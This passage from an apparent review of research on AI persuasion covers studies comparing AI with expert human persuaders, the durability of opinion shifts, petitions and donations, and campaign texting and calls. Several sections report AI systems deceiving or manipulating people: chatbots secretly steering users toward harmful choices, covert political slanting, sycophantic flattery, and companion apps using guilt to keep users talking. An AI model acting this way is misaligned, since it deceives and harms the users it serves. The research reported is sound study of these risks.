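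The human persuaders ranged from online workers to world-champion debaters. The researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm joined. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

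| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | about 14 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best workers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The AI moved people by 13.9 points in the first two experiments, or about 13 points if the third experiment, with the canvassers, is included. It therefore outperformed the debaters before they were coached by 4.6 to 6 points, depending on the analysis. No individual human was reliably better than the AI. The best human, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

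Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. These percentages include people who would have crossed the midpoint anyway, but that can't explain why AI did better than the humans. A shift of about 14 points moved far more people across the midpoint here than in the conversations about conspiracy theories, because participants in those conversations began close to the top of the scale.

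After the debaters lost to the AI, the researchers gave 43 of them two four-hour training sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their results improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

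The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People stayed for just as many exchanges with the restricted AI as before, so the drop can't be explained by people leaving sooner.

The contest suited AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text, with strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared material. A friend, a doctor or a canvasser on the doorstep has advantages that the experiment removed, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The participants had also agreed to hold a conversation for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that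 a single open conversation had a substantial effect (0.36 SD), but that covert persuasion during ordinary use had little.

Kobi Hackenburg is the first author of the *Science* study, the contest with experts and the petition experiments, so one group of researchers has produced much of the evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who work in Taiwan and Germany, used the same instructions with a newer model and got a shift of 12.6 points. That is reassuring, though they had chosen issues on which people were easy to persuade.

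### Do more claims persuade more?

Hackenburg's group attribute the AI's advantage to its *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. A model can recall and write down relevant facts much faster than any human debater, which makes it more persuasive if each fact adds a little to the case.

Several findings support this. In the *Science* study, each extra claim went with a further 0.3 points of movement when the different instructions were compared. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and for 75% among commercial models. In the contest, slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation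 or felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of words did.

However, none of these studies varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Telling a model to use more facts also changes which arguments it makes and how it makes them, and slowing a model down changes the rhythm of the whole conversation. The contest results don't fit the account perfectly either. A 54% increase that amounts to 1.6 extra claims implies that the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation, yet the restricted AI made about 12 and did no better.

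*Just the Facts* tested the role of information more directly, by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

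Taking away facts and reasoning removed about two thirds of the effect. When replies were short, the AI wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), but the effect did not weaken. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more, but a reduction of 2.6 points lies just outside the range its results make plausible.

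People evidently need some facts to be persuaded, but more facts may not always persuade them further. This could depend on the subject. A person may give up a conspiracy theory if one piece of evidence answers their reason for believing it, while a policy usually has many advantages and drawbacks, so a longer list of points has more to add.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why extra claims might persuade. Each claim could add a little to the case, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People could also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If one well-chosen argument is what persuades people, a model that knew its audience could persuade them with far fewer claims. If people are impressed by quantity, padding would work nearly as well as evidence.

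Their data can't separate the three, but they do show that people are poor at noticing errors. When more of their partner's claims were inaccurate, participants were hardly more likely to say that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and just as closely to a feeling of having learned a lot. In these conversations, the accuracy of what people came to believe depended mainly on the model and its instructions.

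### What is left after several months

Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month, and in the *Nature* study, about a third remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their contest a median of ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again.

| Persuader | Immediately (points) | Months later (points) | Share remaining |
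|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with an error range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, while the humans' could easily have been zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5.

Forgetting must slow over time. If people kept 40% of the remaining effect each month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. Instead, most of the loss seems to come early, and a small part of the change lasts much longer. The one-month figures come from different experiments, so they can't show the exact shape of the decline.

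The researchers found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the humans', though they had some reason to expect it would. The AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions formed without much thought are less stable. The researchers also argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling them what they wanted to hear. But that argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained, and the other 11 points may not have been sincere.

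By comparison, the effect of the doorstep conversations in Miami was still there three months later. This suggests that the effect of a conversation can last longer than it did in these text conversations. It doesn't prove that human persuasion lasts longer, because the Miami conversations took place face to face and concerned feelings about a group of people rather than a policy. Repeated conversations with an AI might sustain its effect, but the contest did not test that.

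### From agreeing to signing

A campaign often needs people to do something, such as sign or donate, more than it needs them to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments using eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and animal welfare. Conversations of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

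The second figure is more than twice the increase in turnout from the strongest Michigan letter, which threatened to tell people's neighbours whether they had voted. But these people were already at a screen and could sign a petition in a minute or two, while the Michigan voters had to go to the polls or fill in a ballot days later.

Effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave an extra 8 pence from their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with that organisation when they could switch it to another charity. When they could raise more money by clicking up to 100 times, they made 2.3 extra clicks, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

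The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could go undetected, especially as the effects on signing varied little. Even so, across the same few versions, there was a very strong link between how much people said they had learned and how far their opinions moved, but no such link with signing.

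In the second experiment, instructing the model to provide facts about the issue increased signatures by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies, although that instruction had worked best for changing opinions in the *Science* study. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and building up their commitment step by step, much like the foot-in-the-door technique, increased them by 20.6. Letting the model freely combine all the strategies worked best, at 23.7 points. Even the worst strategy had a large effect, so getting people into the conversation probably matters more than choosing the right technique.

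Opinions and signatures may have moved separately because different people were responding. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The models therefore gained signatures mostly by getting existing supporters to act. Similarly, canvassers in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout but could not change whom people voted for. Getting supporters to act may be enough for a petition, but a campaign that has few supporters, or already has most of their signatures, would gain much less.

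### Giving away a pound

In the last experiment of the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants typed to either a canvasser or Claude, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Each participant then had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

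Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. Some of the difference came from 6 percentage points more people giving something after talking with the AI, but most of it came from donors giving larger amounts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This is surprising because canvassers talk to strangers for their job, but they may have been less at ease with typing.

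About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. The original conversation had raised money on the day, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave this time.

The money was also a bonus that participants had only just received, and nobody could lose more than £1 of it. Charities depend heavily on people who give every month from their own income, and the experiment did not test whether an AI could persuade anyone to do that. Signing a petition is just as small a request, so neither result shows how well an AI would do with a more demanding one.

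## Systems that adapt to the individual

The AI models in the last section answered each person's objections, but they usually began knowing nothing about the person and kept no record afterwards. A system could adapt more closely by learning from how someone responds to it, by using personal data, or by maintaining a relationship for months. Learning from responses has worked well in simple laboratory games, but personal data has usually added little. Relationships are the hardest to study because they take a long time to form.

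### Learning from a person's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that learned to steer people in computer games. They first recorded people playing a game normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program on this simulated player. The program controlled part of the game, such as when rewards appeared, and learned by trial and error which moves led the simulated player to do what the researchers wanted.

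Finally, they ran the program on new people. In two of the three games, the network followed each player's choices and estimated their next one, and the program used that estimate to choose its own move. The program had practised on an imitation of human players because it needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps, far more than volunteers could have provided.

| Game | What the program controlled | Its goal | Result |
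|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, 100 times | When each square pays | Get people to choose one particular square | People chose it 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one shape but not for another | The order of the shapes | Cause mistakes | 11.7 mistakes per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner pays back | Earn as much as possible | It earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

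The program had the least information in the key-pressing game, where it received none about how each person was responding. It could only find an order of shapes that tended to cause mistakes. Nine in ten shapes required a key press, and the program put more of those that didn't towards the end, when people make more mistakes. It still had to spread these shapes out, because people would have become alert if they had seen them all together.

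In the investment game, people received 20 units each round and could give any of them to a partner, played by the program. The amount they gave was tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. The program repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them. The same method can therefore help or exploit people, depending on the goal its operator sets.

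### How timing can favour one of two equal options

The 70% result is surprising because the program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices. But players saw only whether the square they chose had a reward, so they never knew about the rewards they missed. The program assigned rewards to the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

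Suppose each square has 25 rewards over 100 trials, and a player chooses the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. If the rewards fell at random, the player would find one about a quarter of the time on either square. If the program puts all 25 of the target's rewards on the 70 trials when the player chooses it, the player finds a reward there 36% of the time. If it also puts 20 of the other square's rewards on those same trials, the player finds only five in 30 tries on that square, or 17%. The target then seems to be rewarded about twice as often, so a sensible player will keep choosing it.

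In simulations, the program often began by rewarding the target several times in a row, then rewarded it only occasionally. The occasional rewards were enough to keep the simulated player choosing the target, and the program could save the rest for drawing the player back after it chose the other square. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unsuccessful try at the other square. For these players, the program placed the other square's reward on the next turn, when they had usually gone back to the target.

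The 70% is a share of choices, not of people. Players had no reason to prefer either square, and each reward was worth one cent. A program would probably have much less success with people who cared which option they chose.

### A contest between models and hunches

The game with two squares came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They define *choice engineering* as using mathematical models to shape people's choices, whereas choice architecture relies on psychological rules of thumb. For example, an architect who believes in the power of first impressions might put all the target's rewards at the start, while an engineer can use a model of how people learn to search for the best of about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements.

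Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches on a simple learning algorithm instead of people. The engineer's arrangement led it to choose the target 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the architect's and 53% for an arrangement based on the wrong model of learning. Dezfouli and colleagues found that their own method also depended on having the right model. A program trained on a simple learning algorithm led that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but led the network that imitated people to choose it only 58% of the time.

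In the contest itself, 3,521 people each played against one of the entries. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning approach, which came from a hunch that people like regularity. At first, every second choice of the target earned a reward, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they went back to the target.

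Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, about five points more than with the best arrangement fixed in advance. This slightly reduced the rewards they found. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, while the others found 24.6.

The winning algorithm did almost exactly as well as the program Dezfouli and colleagues had trained. The two groups of players may have differed, but the comparison doesn't suggest that machine learning steers people better than a good psychological idea. Both systems adjusted to each player during the game, which probably explains part of their advantage over fixed arrangements.

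### Why conversations are harder to learn from

A conversation offers far more moves than a choice between two squares, so it is much harder to model. The *Science* study took a step in this direction with its reward model, but the gains were small, especially for commercial models. Copying the whole method of Dezfouli and colleagues would require simulated people who change their minds as real people do.

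In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5. About half ended only roughly 4 points closer to the model's side on a 100-point scale. The rest moved about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back.

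An ordinary language model simulated the human participants poorly. It moved towards a naive persuader's side during an argument, while a simulation that tracked several connected beliefs moved slightly away. A persuader that practised on the ordinary model might therefore learn tactics that fail on people. The belief-tracking simulation scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a human, close to the 80 for real participants, but another language model did the scoring, so the simulation's usefulness for training a persuader remains uncertain.

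### Chatbots that recommend the worse option

In the game with two squares, players who clearly favoured one side earned only a few cents less than the others. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could push people towards more harmful decisions. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop, while others dealt with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work.

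Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a cheap product that might not exist and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, exchanged messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another secretly tried to steer participants toward a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

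| Change after the conversation | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful way of coping | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best purchase | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best way of coping | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the helpful chatbot. The gap is 27 to 33 points, depending on which figures are right. That is large, but it is the difference between a chatbot with a harmful goal and one with a helpful goal. Measuring the harmful chatbot's effect alone would require a third group who decided without a chatbot.

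Participants also had little else to base their choices on. The products had no brand names, and nobody was spending their own money. But most people did not notice the deception. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked with a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. Giving the chatbot the list of tactics made it no more effective and may have made its deception easier to notice. In the shopping situations, 29% of people who talked with the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who talked with the version without it.

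All three versions had each participant's results from a short personality test, so Sabour and colleagues can't say whether knowing someone's personality made manipulation easier.

### When the choice involves real money

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a far larger set of experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Besides the conversations about public policy, they asked some participants to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and others to choose between two invented health supplements. In all three settings, the model had either a covert goal alone or instructions to manipulate, and the control group read one-sided cards.

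These are the shares who changed sides among people who had initially leaned the other way:

| Decision | Cards | Covert goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fund should get most of the money | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Whether to support a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Which supplement to prefer | 46% | 41% | 55% |

As with policy, the instruction to manipulate did not reliably change how many people switched funds. For supplements, it made a difference of 14 points, and without it the model did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to its instructions on health questions. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on those questions. The cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

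Actions changed much less than opinions. In the investment task, participants could keep a real bonus of about a pound or stake some of it on the strategy they had chosen. After the cards, 52% staked something, compared with 60% to 62% after a conversation. This increase of 8 to 10 points was much smaller than the increase of nearly 30 points in the share who switched funds. In the policy task, 15% gave part of a bonus to a campaign after a conversation and 12% did after the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In the health task, the conversations made almost no difference to whether people gave up money to try a supplement.

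Neither fund was an obviously bad choice, so these results show how far the model could influence people's decisions, not how much harm it could do. They also may not apply everywhere, since participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to give money in the policy and health tasks, but their existing beliefs strengthened less.

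Some manipulative tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, people changed their views less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged others or cast doubt on people's surroundings. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and the model may have used appeals to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

### Messages matched to the person

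The chatbots in these experiments could adjust to what people typed. Advertisers hoped to do better by knowing people in advance. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three experiments in which Facebook advertisements reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred personality traits, such as whether someone was outgoing, from the pages people had "liked", and matched the advertisements to those traits. Matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

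These large percentages represent few extra buyers. In the beauty retailer experiment, about 3.1 million people saw an advertisement and 390 bought something, or roughly one in 8,000. Raising such a rate by half would bring one more purchase for every 16,000 people. Dean Eckles and colleagues also pointed out that Facebook's software chooses which users see each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw matched advertisements may therefore have differed from those who saw the others.

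Later experimenters avoided that problem by assigning messages themselves. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues chose advertisements for people based on how others with similar characteristics had responded to the same advertisements. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, this targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than other strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested, and using more than one personal characteristic did not increase it.

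In 2025 Francesco Salvi, who later led the bookshop experiment, and colleagues reported a test in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters, human and AI, received details such as their opponent's age, education and politics. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human debater of increasing its opponent's agreement. Without them, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The human debaters did not clearly benefit from the details.

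Other tests found little or no benefit from adapting to the individual. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a test by Argyle and colleagues on nearly 3,700 Americans. Some read a general paragraph arguing against their view on immigration or schools, and others read a paragraph an AI had tailored to their demographic details. Two other groups talked with the AI, either in a debate or in an interview meant to help them persuade themselves. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation moved them more than the general paragraph did.

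Argyle and colleagues checked that all the versions made the same core arguments, so they measured the effect of presentation alone. They didn't test choosing a different argument for each person, which may be the best use of personal data. Models in the *Science* study were free to do this, but personal information still added only 0.4 points. Akbulut and colleagues note that the research conflicts, with Matz and others finding in 2024 that AI messages matched to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that researchers may mean different things by personalisation.

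Another possibility is that models have not been good at using what they could learn about a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model try to persuade a listener to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that changed its choice only if the new facts suited its goals. When o3 could see the program's information and goals, it did very well. When it had to find them out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well either way.

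With human listeners, however, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and its advantage was clear when it could see what the listener knew and valued. It evidently persuaded people without needing to work out what they wanted. Newer models may be better at asking the right questions, which could make personal data more useful than it has been so far.

### Companions and flattery

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may tell it far more than an advertiser could infer from Facebook, and may also come to trust it. A chatbot can win that trust through *sycophancy*, agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they deserve it. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or otherwise harming someone.

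They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. After talking with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Flattery has a similar effect on political opinions. In experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. People considered these chatbots unbiased, but considered chatbots that disagreed with them highly biased.

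A persuader can therefore use flattery to harden the views of people who already agree. To win over opponents, a chatbot has to disagree with them at some point, which could make them trust it less. It might still persuade them if it had built up enough trust beforehand, much as the program in the investment game repaid generously before it began to keep the money. But neither team tested whether people would follow a chatbot that had flattered them for weeks and then argued for something they opposed.

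Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have the simpler goal of keeping people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular apps said goodbye. In 37%, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. But staying a little longer is a small concession, and people who feel manipulated may be less likely to come back.

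Two longer trials looked at dependence. Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers assigned only the version, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship, in trials with about 3,500 people. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but showed more signs of attachment to them.

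These trials lasted a month, which is short for a relationship, and they measured attachment and wellbeing, not whether people would vote, spend or take medicine as the chatbot advised. The studies that did measure decisions lasted a single session, and participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they have yet to test. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, for ethical reasons, so their results may not apply to some of the people most at risk.

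To measure the influence of a relationship with a chatbot, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use either a companion or an ordinary chatbot for months, and then have both give the same advice. Testing harmful advice this way would mean creating an attachment in order to exploit it, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow. Comparing devoted users with everyone else is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because, like the guests who joined the Unification Church, people who become attached to a chatbot may have had weaker ties to others beforehand, and so fewer friends to ask for a second opinion.

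## Reaching people outside paid experiments

In the paid experiments, researchers recruited the participants, chose the topic and told the model to argue openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, released November 2026) tested a chatbot with a hidden political aim on people using it for their own purposes.

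### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from the AI service they already used. For four weeks everyone used an ordinary version of the chatbot, so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups.

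For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to every person. Most supporters heard arguments against it, and opponents heard arguments for it. The chatbot could add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only after the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The last 632 also kept it, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

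After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income (UBI) to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That raised the share to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of its conversations with this group.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
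|---|---|---|
| Shift on three questions about UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no answer | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The shift of 0.034 SD is only just statistically reliable, and the 1-point change could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, while many people in the other group had last heard about UBI days or weeks earlier.

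### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Some participants never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side, but that explains only part of the tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share who did hear it by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those conversations, the average effect on the people who had them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to increase the effect either. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

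Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. The same calculation gives 0.14 SD among people who had an opening for UBI within the last 24 hours, and 0.09 SD among those who had one within the last seven days. These groups were not random, so the figures are rough, but they fit the rapid fading that other teams have found after paid conversations.

The setting probably mattered as well. During the first four weeks, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was similarly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. These conversations moved opinions by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. An unannounced bias can evidently shift opinions more when a person has come to talk about the subject than when the chatbot adds a remark about it while helping with something else.

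Participants who used the persuasive chatbot were more likely than users of the ordinary one to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD), and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They did not use it less during the experiment, but they were paid to use it. A company that pushed harder would be more conspicuous. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

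### How far the result applies

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views about UBI, and it relates to everyday questions about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The payments and suggested topics also created openings for persuasion that a company's ordinary users might not provide.

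Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand, and the consent form told them they might encounter persuasive information. Velez and colleagues also tested only one topic. A company could slant its chatbot's answers slightly on many topics, which would give it more opportunities to persuade people but also give outsiders more chances to detect the bias.

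A small effect could still matter for a chatbot with a huge audience. If 50 million voters used it and the true effect was 1 percentage point, 500,000 of them would give a different answer. But the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the experiment can't show whether the real number would be zero or well over a million. Because the first effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so they didn't measure how long any effect lasted.

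### Texting voters before the midterms

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to start the conversation itself. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported, a few days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, that a growing number of campaigns were using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was using it even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". The campaign supplies approved material and instructions, and the AI can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds.

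In almost all cases a person writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, but most voters don't reply.

| Source of the figure | Messages or people | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, a texting firm, general estimate | not given | not given | 5–10% |
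| The same firm's totals for early 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | about 1% |
| Group supporting a judge in Wisconsin, April 2026 | 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One campaign in the midterms | not given | not given | 1.7% |

NPR reported both the firm's estimate and its totals, which may differ because the firm texted some people more than once. The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The last row comes from a CBS report that Tadepalli quotes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He adds that 10% to 20% of the people who replied to that campaign stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

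If a campaign with these rates texted a million people, about 17,000 would reply, and 1,700 to 3,400 of them would stay. Assuming one in ten of those who stay changes their vote, the campaign would gain 170 to 340 votes. The reply and stay rates come from a single campaign. A much more generous assumption is that everyone who replies is as easy to move as the people in the open conversation about UBI, where the effect was 21 percentage points. The campaign would then change about 3,600 minds, or 0.36% of the people it texted, and some of those would change back before voting.

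Plain reminders may do about as well. In the 2018 midterms, ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 voters per million, according to Northeastern University. Getting someone to vote is different from changing whom they vote for, but a reminder can work on people who never reply to it.

Campaigns may also lose some goodwill by using AI. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People found outreach from a chatbot less acceptable, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation behind it, than outreach from a human campaigner. They reacted similarly to outreach that openly aimed to persuade rather than inform. However, using AI did not clearly reduce their stated willingness to take part. In California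 and North Dakota, voters will know when they are texting with a campaign's virtual assistant, because campaigns must tell them in the first message.

### Phone calls

Most experiments on AI persuasion have used typed conversations, but in an experiment published in *PNAS*, Ethan Busby and colleagues had AI agents telephone about 4,300 Americans. According to Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (2026), participants first gave their views on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor, and the AI then argued with them about one of the two. The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that the calls lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices.

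On average, people moved towards the side the AI had argued for, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports that female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, but that finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

The experiment shows that AI can persuade people by voice, not only in writing. It gives little evidence of how many voters a campaign could reach this way, because the participants belonged to a survey panel and had agreed to take a call from an AI. Many people don't answer calls from strangers. American law also restricts these calls. After voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in a primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that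 AI-generated voices in automated calls are illegal unless the recipient has consented.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

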